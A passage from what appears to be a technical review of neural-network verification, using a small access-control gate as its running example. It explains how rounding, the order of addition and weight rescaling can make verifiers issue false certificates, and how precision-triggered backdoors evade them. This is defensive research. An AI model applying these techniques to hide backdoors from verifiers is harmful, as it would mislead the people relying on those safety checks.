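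N(v)ⱼ − N(v)ᵢ > εLᵢⱼ for every other output i.

Moving the input by at most ε changes the difference by at most εLᵢⱼ. If the check succeeds, the difference stays positive, so j still has the highest output.

The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant by multiplying the operator norms of the layers. The *operator norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product is a valid Lipschitz constant for the network because ReLU never moves two vectors further apart. Both layers of the running gate have operator norm √2, so L = 2. This is somewhat conservative, since the smallest valid constant is √3, or about 1.73. For the request r = 0, s = 1 and t = 0, y = −3/2, so the gate denies every input less than (3/2)/2 = 0.75 away from this request.

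Earlier software by Leino and colleagues estimated operator norms by *power iteration*. This method starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by MᵀM, where M is the layer's matrix, and measures how much M stretches the result. M stretches no vector by more than its operator norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below, and an underestimate makes the check too lenient.

Power iteration can lead to a false certificate for the running gate. Suppose it starts on the first layer with the vector (0, 0, 1), which changes only t. Multiplying by MᵀM returns the same vector every time, so the estimate stays at 1 instead of the correct √2. The network's constant then comes out as √2, and the check certifies the request above for ε = 1 because 3/2 is more than √2. But the input r = 0.5, s = 0.5 and t = 0.6 is only about 0.93 away, and the gate allows it with y = 0.1. A random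 starting vector would almost never cause this exact failure, but stopping after finitely many steps can still leave the estimate too low.

Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with *Gram iteration*, which approaches the operator norm from above. Each step replaces the current matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the operator norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never less than the operator norm. After n steps, the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm is therefore an upper bound on the operator norm of the original matrix. For the gate's first layer, the bound is 1.732 before any steps, 1.495 after one and 1.425 after two; the true value is about 1.414.

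The certifier computes with exact fractions. To keep them manageable, it cuts each matrix entry to 16 decimal places at every step and adds a bound on the resulting error. It also uses a square-root routine that never returns less than the true value.

The older software also had plain bugs. To avoid dividing by zero, it added a small constant during power iteration, which made its estimates far too low for layers with tiny weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The software then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. The researchers found successful attacks within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug made the software certify any output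 whose entries were all equal, at every ε, although an input that produces such an output is on a decision boundary. A proof on paper that the method is sound would not have revealed either bug.

The verified certifier gives useful results on networks much larger than a gate:

| Images | Accuracy | ε | Certified robust | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.74% | 17 minutes |
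| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 89.1% | 0.25 | 83.65% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 57.7% | 0.141 | 46.12% | 19 hours |

After computing the constants once, the certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per output, regardless of the network's size. Its certified percentages are within 0.3 points of the older software's on the same networks. These networks were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, and an ordinary network would probably do much worse.

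The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with real-number arithmetic and no biases. The running gate has biases, but supporting them should be easy because they cancel in N(v) − N(u). The proof also takes several standard facts about matrices and vectors as axioms, including the two behind Gram iteration. These are textbook results, but a typo in one could undermine the theorem.

For access control, the larger limitation is that each certificate covers only one valid request. Two different whole-number requests are always at least 1 apart, so no other request lies within the certified distance of 0.75. The certificate helps if the encoder might add noise to the inputs, but it doesn't prove policy soundness.

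### From a network to the system around it

A controller's decisions affect its own later inputs, so a property of the network alone doesn't establish that the system is safe. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the problem in two. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it and W the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole system, they choose a property ψ of the network and prove

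ψ(N) and, for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

A neural network verifier proves the first part, and a person proves the second in a proof assistant without needing to know anything about the network's weights.

Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the car's position changes by its velocity plus the wind speed. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network reads the current sensor reading x₀ and the previous one x₁, and its output is added to the velocity. The property ψ is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

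|N(x) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

In other words, the network must stay within 1.25 of the simple rule x₁ − 2x₀. Let δ be the difference between the network's output and that rule. Substituting this into the equations of motion makes the velocity and the earlier positions cancel, which leaves

next position = change in wind − 2 × current sensor error + previous sensor error + δ.

The first three terms on the right are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in size, and the fourth is less than 1.25, so the next position is less than 3 units from the centre. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25, and ψ applies again. So if the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, it stays within 3 units of the centre forever. Methods that simulate all possible trajectories usually give guarantees only for a limited time.

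The researchers connect the two parts with Vehicle, a small language in which the user writes ψ once. Vehicle translates ψ into a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and definitions for a proof assistant. Earlier versions supported only the proof assistant Agda. The 2026 version adds Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, and the researchers proved the car's safety in all four. In Rocq, they also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. The device's model uses differential equations, whereas the car's uses discrete steps. They believe this is the first such proof in a general-purpose proof assistant.

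Samuel Teuber and colleagues had earlier used a different method, based on *differential dynamic logic*, which describes systems that combine program steps with differential equations. In this logic, the formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of the system α. They used the prover KeYmaera X to show that the system is safe as long as the controller chooses from a set of allowed actions, and a separate solver, NCubeV, to show that the network always does so.

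The allowed set often requires nonlinear constraints. For example, a car at speed v that can brake at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so its safety condition is quadratic. NCubeV supports polynomial constraints, which most verifiers do not. But according to Daggitt and colleagues, Teuber's group joined the two proofs on paper, so no program checked that both used the same property of the network. Vehicle generates both versions of the property from one source, which prevents copying errors but adds Vehicle's compiler to the trusted base.

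The verifier's answer is the weakest part of both routes, because the theorem about the whole system depends on trusting the solver unless the proof assistant checks a certificate for ψ(N). In principle, one could combine Vehicle with a certificate checker such as the one in Imandra.

TorchLean is meant to keep both parts in Lean. Its controller example uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere, and that never increases as the system runs. Bounds on this quantity and its rate of change over a region would prove stability there. So far, George and colleagues report a numerical bound only for a training loss on a small box, which is well short of a stability proof.

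The same division would suit a gate. Policy soundness would be ψ, and Φ could be a property of the whole server, such as never releasing a secret file to a user without a second factor. The proof that ψ implies Φ covers every function that satisfies ψ, so only ψ would have to be proved again after the gate is retrained.

### A precise meaning for verification queries

A verifier and a proof assistant can share a property only if it means the same thing in both. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification problems, did not guarantee this. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that it had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It also could not specify whether a property concerned real or floating-point numbers, and it had no mathematical definition of what a query meant.

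In version 2.0, the question of whether the running gate ever allows a forbidden request can look like this, after a line that gives the version number:

```
(declare-network gate
  (declare-input X float32 [3])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (or (== X[2] 0.0) (>= (- X[1] X[0]) 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))
```

The three entries of X are r, s and t. The assertions describe a counterexample, a request that the gate allows even though the second factor is missing or the sensitivity exceeds the role by at least 1. If no input satisfies both assertions, the gate is sound on whole-number requests.

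The word `float32` means that the query is about 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues also show how to derive a version of the language in which the same kind of query is about real numbers. If a solver treats the network as a real-valued function, presenting its answer as one about floating-point numbers then contradicts the standard.

A VNN-LIB query is incomplete on its own because the network is in a separate file. That file is normally in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks that has no formal semantics and changes over time. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a *network theory*, a list of what any file format must provide, including the available number types, the sets of values they represent, and the function that each network computes. A new version of ONNX then needs a new network theory but no new version of VNN-LIB.

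They formalized the whole standard in Agda, which checks that its grammar, types and meaning fit together. This makes it possible to state proofs about a particular network or solver, but does not itself prove anything about one. For example, a developer could prove that a tool checks every alternative joined by "or", which would rule out the bug that Troxell and colleagues found.

The ONNX file format does not yet have a formal semantics. A working group began writing one for part of the format in 2024 but has not announced a release date. Until one exists for ONNX, a proof that starts from an ONNX file has to assume that the solver, the proof assistant and the deployed software all read the file in the same way.

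## Does a proof over real numbers cover the program that runs?

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. The deployed program computes with numbers of limited precision, so it can return a different result for the same input. The proof still holds for the program if this difference is always smaller than the margin by which the proof succeeds.

### How rounding can open the gate

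A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format, float32, has 24 significant digits, and the 64-bit format, float64, has 53. Float32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, but only every second one from there to 2²⁵, every fourth from 2²⁵ to 2²⁶, and so on. After each operation, the machine rounds the exact result to the nearest number that the format can represent.

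Near 10⁸, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart. Suppose the builder of the running gate adds two hidden neurons that always output 10⁸, and gives one an output weight of 1 and the other an output weight of −1. The program then computes

y = (((10⁸ − h₁) − h₂) − 10⁸) + 1/2.

In real arithmetic the two large terms cancel, so y is still 1/2 − h₁ − h₂ and the proof of policy soundness still holds. In float32, 10⁸ − h₁ rounds back to 10⁸ because h₁ is at most 3. Subtracting h₂, which is at most 1, changes nothing either. Both penalties are lost to rounding, so y is always 0.5 and the gate allows all 32 requests, including the 22 that the policy forbids.

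The result also depends on the order in which the program adds the terms:

| Order of operations | y in float32 | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| (((10⁸ − h₁) − h₂) − 10⁸) + 1/2 | always 1/2 | allows every request |
| (((1/2 − h₁) − h₂) + 10⁸) − 10⁸ | always 0 | denies every request |
| (((10⁸ − 10⁸) − h₁) − h₂) + 1/2 | 1/2 − h₁ − h₂ | correct |

In float64, all three orders give the correct answer, because neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A developer who tests the gate in float64 but deploys it in float32 would therefore miss the error during testing.

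Very large numbers cause a different problem, overflow. The largest float32 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and any result well beyond it becomes infinity. If a program adds 3 × 10³⁸ twice and then subtracts it twice, the total becomes infinite at the second addition and stays infinite, so y > 0 and the gate allows the request. A program that totals the positive and negative terms separately computes infinity minus infinity, which gives a special value called "not a number". Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. Code that allows a request only if y > 0 would therefore deny it, but code that denies a request if y ≤ 0 and otherwise allows it would allow it.

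The original gate has none of these problems. Its intermediate results are all multiples of 1/2 and at most 4 in absolute value, so float32 computes every step without rounding. The altered gate doesn't meet Bhattacharjee and colleagues' condition for exact addition in any order, because its output terms total more than 400 million units of 1/2, and the limit is 2²⁴ units. The original gate is also exact in float16, which has 11 significant bits and therefore a lower limit of 2,048 units.

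In general, a theorem about the real-number model does not limit what the floating-point program can compute, because rounding can do much more than lose small terms. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that for any real-valued function, some floating-point network matches its rounded values exactly on all inputs between −1 and 1. This holds even for networks without ReLU or any other nonlinear step. Over the real numbers, such a network computes only a linear function, so any nonlinear behavior comes from rounding.

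### One network, many programs

A network file usually doesn't determine the exact sequence of operations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that the ONNX format does not specify the order of additions, and lists several reasons why the order varies. Parallel hardware splits a sum into parts and combines them in whatever order they finish. Some software chooses an algorithm for an operation according to the workload, or merges neighbouring layers to save time. Standard mathematical libraries also differ in how they round functions such as the exponential.

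Some software departs from the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic. Toby Murray tested the machine-learning library TensorFlow and found that in float32 it replaces extremely small results with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off.

These differences explain why some counterexamples in the 2025 verifier competition worked on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future research should look for counterexamples that work on different hardware. For a security gate, the bigger worry is that a request it correctly denies on the test machine might get through on the production server.

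### Sound for the model, unsound for the program

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of verifier soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact real-number output. It is practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce. Many verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up to account for their own rounding errors, but this makes them only theoretically sound.

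In the altered gate, the request r = 0, s = 3 and t = 0 gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and an exact score of −3.5. A verifier that uses float32 interval arithmetic and follows the first order in the table places 10⁸ − h₁ between 10⁸ − 8 and 10⁸ after rounding outward, and it ends with −15.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. This range contains both the exact score and the program's output of 0.5, so the verifier correctly fails to prove that the gate denies the request. If the verifier follows the third order instead, nothing needs rounding, and it computes y as exactly −3.5. This is correct for the real-number model, but a program that uses the first order still allows the request.

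Szász and colleagues proved that if the deployment may add terms in any order, there is always some sum for which interval arithmetic in one order misses an output that another order produces. The more precise methods based on linear relaxation and zonotopes have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic. Simple rules for choosing a safe order, such as adding the largest terms first, don't always find the lowest possible output. The researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

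Their theorem also suggests using, as a remedy, interval arithmetic that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the program. This is practically sound if the program always uses one known order.

To test existing verifiers, the researchers hid backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits, triggered by the computing environment rather than the input. Each backdoor contained a sum whose result, like that of the sum in the altered gate, depends on the precision or the order of addition. One backdoored network was 98.11% accurate in float64 and 0.11% accurate in float32. Another was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11% accurate when the same processor handled them one by one.

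The researchers ran ten verifier configurations, including three of β-CROWN, on four such networks. All ten detected the easiest backdoor, but none detected the one triggered by precision or the hardest of those triggered by order. That order-triggered backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so it shows a gap in the verifiers' coverage rather than a working attack. The other three backdoors did activate.

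Earlier attacks exploited rounding in other ways. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers. Dániel Zombori and colleagues then built a backdoored network that a complete verifier reported as robust. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack exploited numerical errors in the verifier's optimization software, so it did not work on verifiers that rely only on bound propagation. The newer backdoors exploit the difference between the model and the program, which a verifier cannot remove by calculating more precisely.

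### False certificates from a verified certifier

The robustness certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which has a proof in Dafny, computes with exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. It also overestimates how quickly a network's output can change, which might leave enough room for rounding errors in the network. Murray, one of the certifier's developers, tested whether it does on the certifier's three original image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

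The first search looked for pairs of inputs for which the certifier guarantees the same decision but the float32 program gives different decisions. It stopped after finding 30 pairs for each classifier. The inputs in each pair were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, far too close to matter in practice, but they prove that the certificates are not sound for the program.

The second search was closer to ordinary use. It started from certified test images, used the certifier's standard distances (0.3 for the digit classifier), and covered only images with 8-bit pixel values. It found no false certificates, which is reassuring about normally trained networks, although it could have missed some.

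Murray then altered the digit classifier in much the same way as the gate had been altered. He added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This made the rounding errors about a million times larger but barely changed the real-number model. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the certified distance that the program classified differently, so at least 24 certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for the clothing classifier and at least 370 for the classifier of objects and animals, or 7.9% of those issued for objects and animals.

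The Dafny theorem covers only networks without biases, so strictly speaking it does not apply to the altered classifiers. However, the first search found counterexamples for all three original classifiers, which the theorem does cover. The theorem is still correct, because it is about real arithmetic. But anyone who can choose a network's weights can make real-number certificates misleading while the network still passes ordinary accuracy tests.

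### Bounding the rounding separately

Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Murray's certifier therefore keeps the constant for the real-number model and adds a separate bound on rounding.

The bound rests on a standard model of floating-point arithmetic. Each operation changes its exact result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. (Results very close to zero need a tiny additional allowance.) If a neuron adds n terms, the total error is at most

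((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the terms' absolute values),

whatever order the program uses. In the original gate, the output is a sum of three terms whose absolute values total at most 4.5, so rounding in that sum changes y by less than a millionth. In the altered gate, there are five terms and the total is about 2 × 10⁸, so the bound is about 60. Forbidden requests miss the threshold by as little as 1/2, so a proof that includes this bound succeeds for the original gate and fails for the altered one, as it should.

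For deeper networks, the certifier calculates a limit D on the accumulated error after each layer:

Dᵢ = αᵢDᵢ₋₁ + βᵢ.

Here αᵢ limits how much layer i can magnify errors from earlier layers, and βᵢ limits the new errors that it introduces. At each layer, the certifier first checks that nothing can overflow, because the error model would not apply otherwise. It then certifies an input x for distance ε if, for every competing class,

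m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m is the program's margin between the winning output and the competing one, L is the Lipschitz constant for that margin, and E₁ and E₂ are rounding bounds. The proof starts with the program's output at x and uses E₁ to reach the real-number output there. It uses L to move to any input within ε, and E₂ to return to the program's output at that input.

These bounds assume the worst case at every layer. If the user can test the network before deploying it, the certifier can tighten the bounds by also running the network in float64 and measuring how large its values and errors are.

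The new certifier rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. On the altered classifiers, it certified nothing at the standard distances. The following table gives the percentage of test cases that each tool both classified correctly and certified. It also includes ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding:

| Data | Murray, real numbers | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | ERAN, real numbers | ERAN, float32 |
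|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | not run | not run |

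Murray's certifier loses few certificates when it accounts for rounding, except on CIFAR-10. The loss is greater there because the inputs are much larger relative to the certified distance, which makes the rounding bound large compared with the margin. Network size doesn't explain it, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point. Both tools keep all their certificates in float64 and certify nothing in float16.

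The comparison favours ERAN in some ways. ERAN's own float32 setting certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, so Murray used a modified version that deliberately undercounts some of the rounding. ERAN also had to certify a smaller region around each image. But all the networks were trained to keep Lipschitz constants small, which suits Murray's method. The most informative comparison is therefore how much less each tool certifies in float32 than over real numbers. This drop is far larger for ERAN on every image network except MNIST. Murray attributes this to ERAN's analysis making a rounding allowance for every multiplication. These allowances compound from layer to layer, whereas Murray's method adds a single term to the final margin.

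Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-time calculation of the matrix norms. For CIFAR-10 this calculation takes 20 seconds, while the earlier certifier, which used exact fractions, needed many hours. The new certifier computes the norms in float64 and tracks the rounding error, so the result is still a true upper bound.

### What the Rocq proof covers

Murray proved all the numbered theorems in Rocq. The proofs rely on sixteen axioms. Ten state that the operator norm exists and has standard properties, such as never exceeding the Frobenius norm. The other six come from Rocq's standard library. An extension to software that replaces tiny results with zero, as TensorFlow does, is proved only on paper.

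The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. Murray checked that its real-arithmetic part reproduces the outputs of the earlier verified certifier on three networks, and audited the rest by hand. A bug could still produce a false certificate, as ordinary bugs did in the unverified software that Tobler and colleagues examined.

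Murray developed the Rocq proofs and the Python program with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. This adds little risk to the proofs, because Rocq checked them and Murray reviewed the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, but the Python program had no such checks.

For access control, the rounding bound is more useful than the certificates, which each cover only inputs near one particular input. If a proof over the real numbers shows that y is at most −m for every forbidden request, and rounding always changes y by less than m, then the program also denies every forbidden request. For the original gate, m is 1/2, and rounding in both layers together changes y by at most a few millionths.

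### Verifying the exact operations

One can verify the exact operations the program performs instead of allowing for the worst possible rounding. This avoids false alarms like the one for the third order in the table of the altered gate, where the general bound of 60 rules out a proof even though the program is correct.

One way to cover the program that runs is to translate the network into C and use a general-purpose software verifier that models every bit. This can also detect overflow and coding mistakes. But these tools scale poorly. Murray cites a benchmark by Edoardo Manino and colleagues in which the largest network has 170,000 parameters and the verifiers solve few of the problems. TorchLean's bit-level model of float32 is also very slow. Speed is not a serious obstacle, though, for a gate with a handful of neurons.

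Another way is to fix the order of operations and use interval arithmetic that follows it, as the theorem of Szász and colleagues permits. The user must then control everything that could change the order, including the compiler, the libraries, the hardware and how many requests the program processes together. This is difficult for a large network on a graphics processor. It is easier for a small gate, which can run as a few lines of ordinary code on a single processor core, with the compiler set not to rearrange floating-point operations. The guarantee no longer holds if someone moves the gate to a different platform.

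### Whole-number networks

A gate can avoid rounding by using only whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. The doubled version of the running gate, 1 − 2h₁ − 2h₂, uses only whole numbers, and its value is always between −7 and 1.

Overflow is still possible. Suppose a developer multiplies the doubled gate by 32, to give y = 32 − 64h₁ − 64h₂, and stores the result in a signed 8-bit number (−128 to 127). For r = 0, s = 3 and t = 0, the correct score is −224. On a machine where overflowing numbers wrap around, this becomes −224 + 256 = 32, and the gate allows the worst possible request. It also allows three other forbidden requests. A proof therefore has to bound every intermediate result as well as the final decision. This is easy for the running gate, and a 32-bit total leaves ample room.

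Most networks have fractional weights, so using whole numbers means changing the network. *Quantization* replaces the weights and intermediate values with low-precision numbers, often 8-bit. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes a typical layer, which computes a weighted sum in whole numbers, divides it by a power of two and rounds down, then limits the result to a fixed range.

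A proof about the original network does not cover the quantized one. For example, rounding the example gate's bias of 1/2 to a whole number gives either 0 or 1. With a bias of 0, the gate denies every request. With a bias of 1, it still makes the right decisions, but some forbidden requests score exactly 0, which leaves no margin. Doubling all the weights before rounding avoids the problem. In general, the safe procedure is to quantize first and then prove the property of the quantized network.

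Rounding inside the layers makes such a proof harder. It turns each ReLU from two straight lines into a staircase with many flat steps, so linear programming methods become very inefficient. Henzinger and colleagues used an SMT solver that works on individual bits. They made it up to a thousand times faster, partly by computing some values in advance and giving each variable only the bits it needs. A gate whose weights are whole numbers needs no rounding between layers. As long as nothing overflows, it computes the same values as its real-number model, so a proof over the real numbers also covers the program.

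### How hard the problem is in theory

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is *PSPACE-hard* if the property is a formula about the individual bits of the output. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Its hardest problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that polynomial memory is also sufficient for fixed-point numbers, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) proves the same result for networks that take graphs as input.

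The PSPACE result depends on treating the number of bits as part of the problem. A short description can specify numbers with 2ᵏ bits, and the hardness proof uses these numbers to store whole truth tables. Real processors use 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits. Alsmann and colleagues proved that if the network already uses a given format of this kind, verification is NP-complete, as it is over the real numbers. They attribute the rise from NP to PSPACE to the more expressive language for properties, but the language alone is not enough, since verification with the same language stays NP-complete when the format is fixed.

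A small gate may have few enough inputs to check them all. With three 8-bit features, there are 2²⁴ possible inputs. Checking them would take about 17 seconds at the speed Jia and Rinard achieved when enumerating the inputs of their larger aircraft network. If the deployed program always performs the same operations, running the check on that program covers both rounding and overflow.

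## How is a security policy stated as a property of a network?

The running gate's policy has the simplest possible form, a set F of forbidden requests that the gate must deny. Other security requirements compare the gate's scores on two requests, or concern a gate whose stored weights have changed. Wurm worked out how hard several of these are to check for ReLU networks in general. In the table, y(x) is the score of request x.

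| Requirement | Formula | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden region | y(x) ≤ 0 for every x in F | co-NP-complete |
| Monotonicity | y(x) ≤ y(x′) whenever x′ has more privilege than x | co-NP-complete |
| Non-interference | y(x) = y(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in secret inputs | co-NP-complete |
| No trigger | no setting of certain inputs gives y(x) > 0 for every x that contains it | finding a trigger is Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
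| Safety under weight changes | y(x) ≤ 0 for every x in F and all weights within a tolerance | ∀ℝ-complete |

As with ordinary ReLU verification, proving a co-NP-complete requirement may take exponentially many cases. The other two classes come up below.

### More privilege should never hurt

Raising the role level, adding a second factor, or requesting a less sensitive resource should never turn an allowed request into a denied one. The running gate is monotone in this sense, and this follows from its weights without any search. The role r enters h₁ with weight −1, and h₁ enters y with weight −1, so raising r never lowers y. The same argument works for any ReLU network in which the product of the weights along every path from an input to the output is nonnegative.

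Training seldom produces this pattern of signs. For an arbitrary network, checking monotonicity is as hard as checking a forbidden region, and Wurm considers it reasonable to build networks that are monotone by design instead. Some verifiers can already check monotonicity. Kaulen and colleagues list it among the competition's properties for networks that estimate how many database records a query will match.

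Monotonicity can make soundness much easier to prove, although it doesn't guarantee soundness, since a gate that allows everything is monotone. If a monotone gate denies the request r = 3, s = 0 and t = 0, it must also deny every other request without a second factor, because none of them has a higher role or a less sensitive resource. The remaining forbidden requests have t = 1 and s > r. Testing the pairs (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3) for r and s covers all of these, so four tests replace 22.

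Wurm's definition is stricter than a gate needs because it compares scores. If the score falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as the role rises, the network violates the definition, but the gate still allows the request.

### Inputs that should not matter

The four tests are not enough if the score can also depend on the 64-bit identifier. The backdoored gate from the section on testing is monotone in r, s and t, yet it lets in anyone whose identifier matches the secret pattern.

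*Non-interference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, rules this out. It divides the inputs into public and secret and requires that changing the secret inputs never change the output. An observer who sees only the output then learns nothing about the secret. If we treat the identifier as secret, the original gate passes because its weights on the identifier are zero, while the backdoored gate fails because the secret pattern changes its score. Once non-interference and monotonicity are proved, the four tests establish soundness for all 32 × 2⁶⁴ requests.

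The designer has to choose the secret inputs carefully. Sensitivity cannot be one of them, because an access gate has to reveal something about it. For example, a user with r = 1 and t = 1 who gets access learns that s is at most 1.

To verify non-interference, Wurm makes two copies of the network, gives them the same public inputs but separate secret ones, and checks whether their outputs can differ. An existing verifier can do this check once someone has built the doubled network. The original VNN-LIB format could refer to only one network at a time, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that properties of this kind needed special tooling.

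A trained network will usually fail the exact version. Wurm expects the output to depend at least slightly on the secret if the secret correlates with anything in the training data. He proposes instead comparing the sets of outputs that two groups of inputs can produce and allowing a small difference. That problem may be harder, since its best known upper bound is one level above co-NP. For a gate, it is simpler to require the same decision instead of the same score. This is still a statement about all pairs of requests, so it remains in co-NP by Wurm's general result.

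### Triggers

A *trigger* is a setting of some inputs that makes the gate allow a request whatever the other inputs are. In the backdoored gate, the secret identifier is a trigger.

In the original gate, r = 3 and t = 1 meet the definition of a trigger, because the policy lets a user with the highest role and a second factor open every resource. A search for backdoors should therefore cover only inputs that the policy does not use.

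The class Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of the form "is there a τ such that, for all x, …". Even after guessing the right trigger, one still has to prove that it works on every input, which is itself a co-NP problem. Wurm proved that finding triggers is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if each input in the trigger can take only finitely many values. In that case, a complete scanner needs more than a polynomial number of calls to a verifier, unless several complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

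Letting the trigger take fractional values simplifies the search because gradients can then guide it, but Wurm shows that this can produce false alarms. In his networks, one unit responds when a yes-or-no input is above 1/2 and another when it is below. At exactly 1/2 neither responds, and a clean network can appear to have a trigger that no actual input could contain. He suggests this may be one reason some backdoor scanners report triggers that nobody planted. It is not yet known whether the fractional version is equally hard.

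If the policy can be written as a formula, a soundness proof makes the trigger search unnecessary, because a sound gate denies every forbidden request, whatever identifier it carries. Soundness also rules out narrower backdoors, such as an identifier that opens only one file. Wurm's definition would miss such a backdoor unless the search were restricted to that file. Soundness therefore gives the stronger guarantee, even though it belongs to the lower class. Trigger searches are mainly useful when nobody can write down which inputs the network should reject.

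### When the stored weights change

A proof about fixed weights no longer applies if a hardware fault or an attacker changes them in memory. Suppose each of the gate's five non-zero weights can be off by up to δ, while everything else stays exact. For r = 2, s = 3 and t = 1, the first neuron can fall to

h₁ = 3(1 − δ) − 2(1 + δ) = 1 − 5δ.

The weight that carries h₁ to the output can also shrink to 1 − δ in absolute value, so the score can rise to

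y = 1/2 − (1 − δ)(1 − 5δ).

The gate still denies the request as long as δ is at most about 0.09. This forbidden request has the smallest margin for error, so the whole policy holds for errors of up to 9% in these weights.

The calculation multiplies uncertain weights together, which turns a linear problem into a polynomial one. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Its hardest problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. The class ∀ℝ is the counterpart for asking whether no solution exists. Wurm proved that finding a harmful change to the weights is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without any ReLU, and even if the tolerances shrink as the network grows. With fixed weights, those networks are linear and easy to verify.

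Adding the weights as variables to a mixed-integer program doesn't work, because it makes the constraints nonlinear. Interval arithmetic still gives valid bounds, but they may be too loose to prove safety.

Wurm's hardness proof relies on the network using some weights in two places, as image networks do. The complexity is still unknown for networks that use each weight once, like the running gate, and for faults that affect only one weight. This hardly matters for a gate this small, because every single-bit fault can be tested. The gate has eight weights and three biases, counting zeros. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they allow 352 different single-bit faults, and testing all 22 forbidden requests under each fault takes 7,744 runs. The gate would fail this test, because flipping the sign of the weight from h₁ to the output gives y = 1/2 + h₁ − h₂, which favors requests for resources above the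 user's level. Such faults call for protection outside the network, and Wurm mentions that redundancy and error-correcting memory are already in use.

### What worst-case hardness means for a small gate

These results describe how the work grows for the hardest networks of each size, so they don't establish that any particular network is hard. Wurm's basic construction turns a logical formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 4n + 2m + 1 neurons. For example, a formula with five variables and ten clauses becomes a network with 41 neurons, and anyone can settle that formula by trying 32 assignments.

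A network with few neurons can still pose a hard problem, though. The backdoored gate has only three hidden neurons, yet trying its identifiers one at a time is infeasible, while interval propagation finds the pattern immediately. Neither result follows from the problem's complexity class.

What the results do rule out, under standard assumptions, is a tool that answers these questions quickly for every network.

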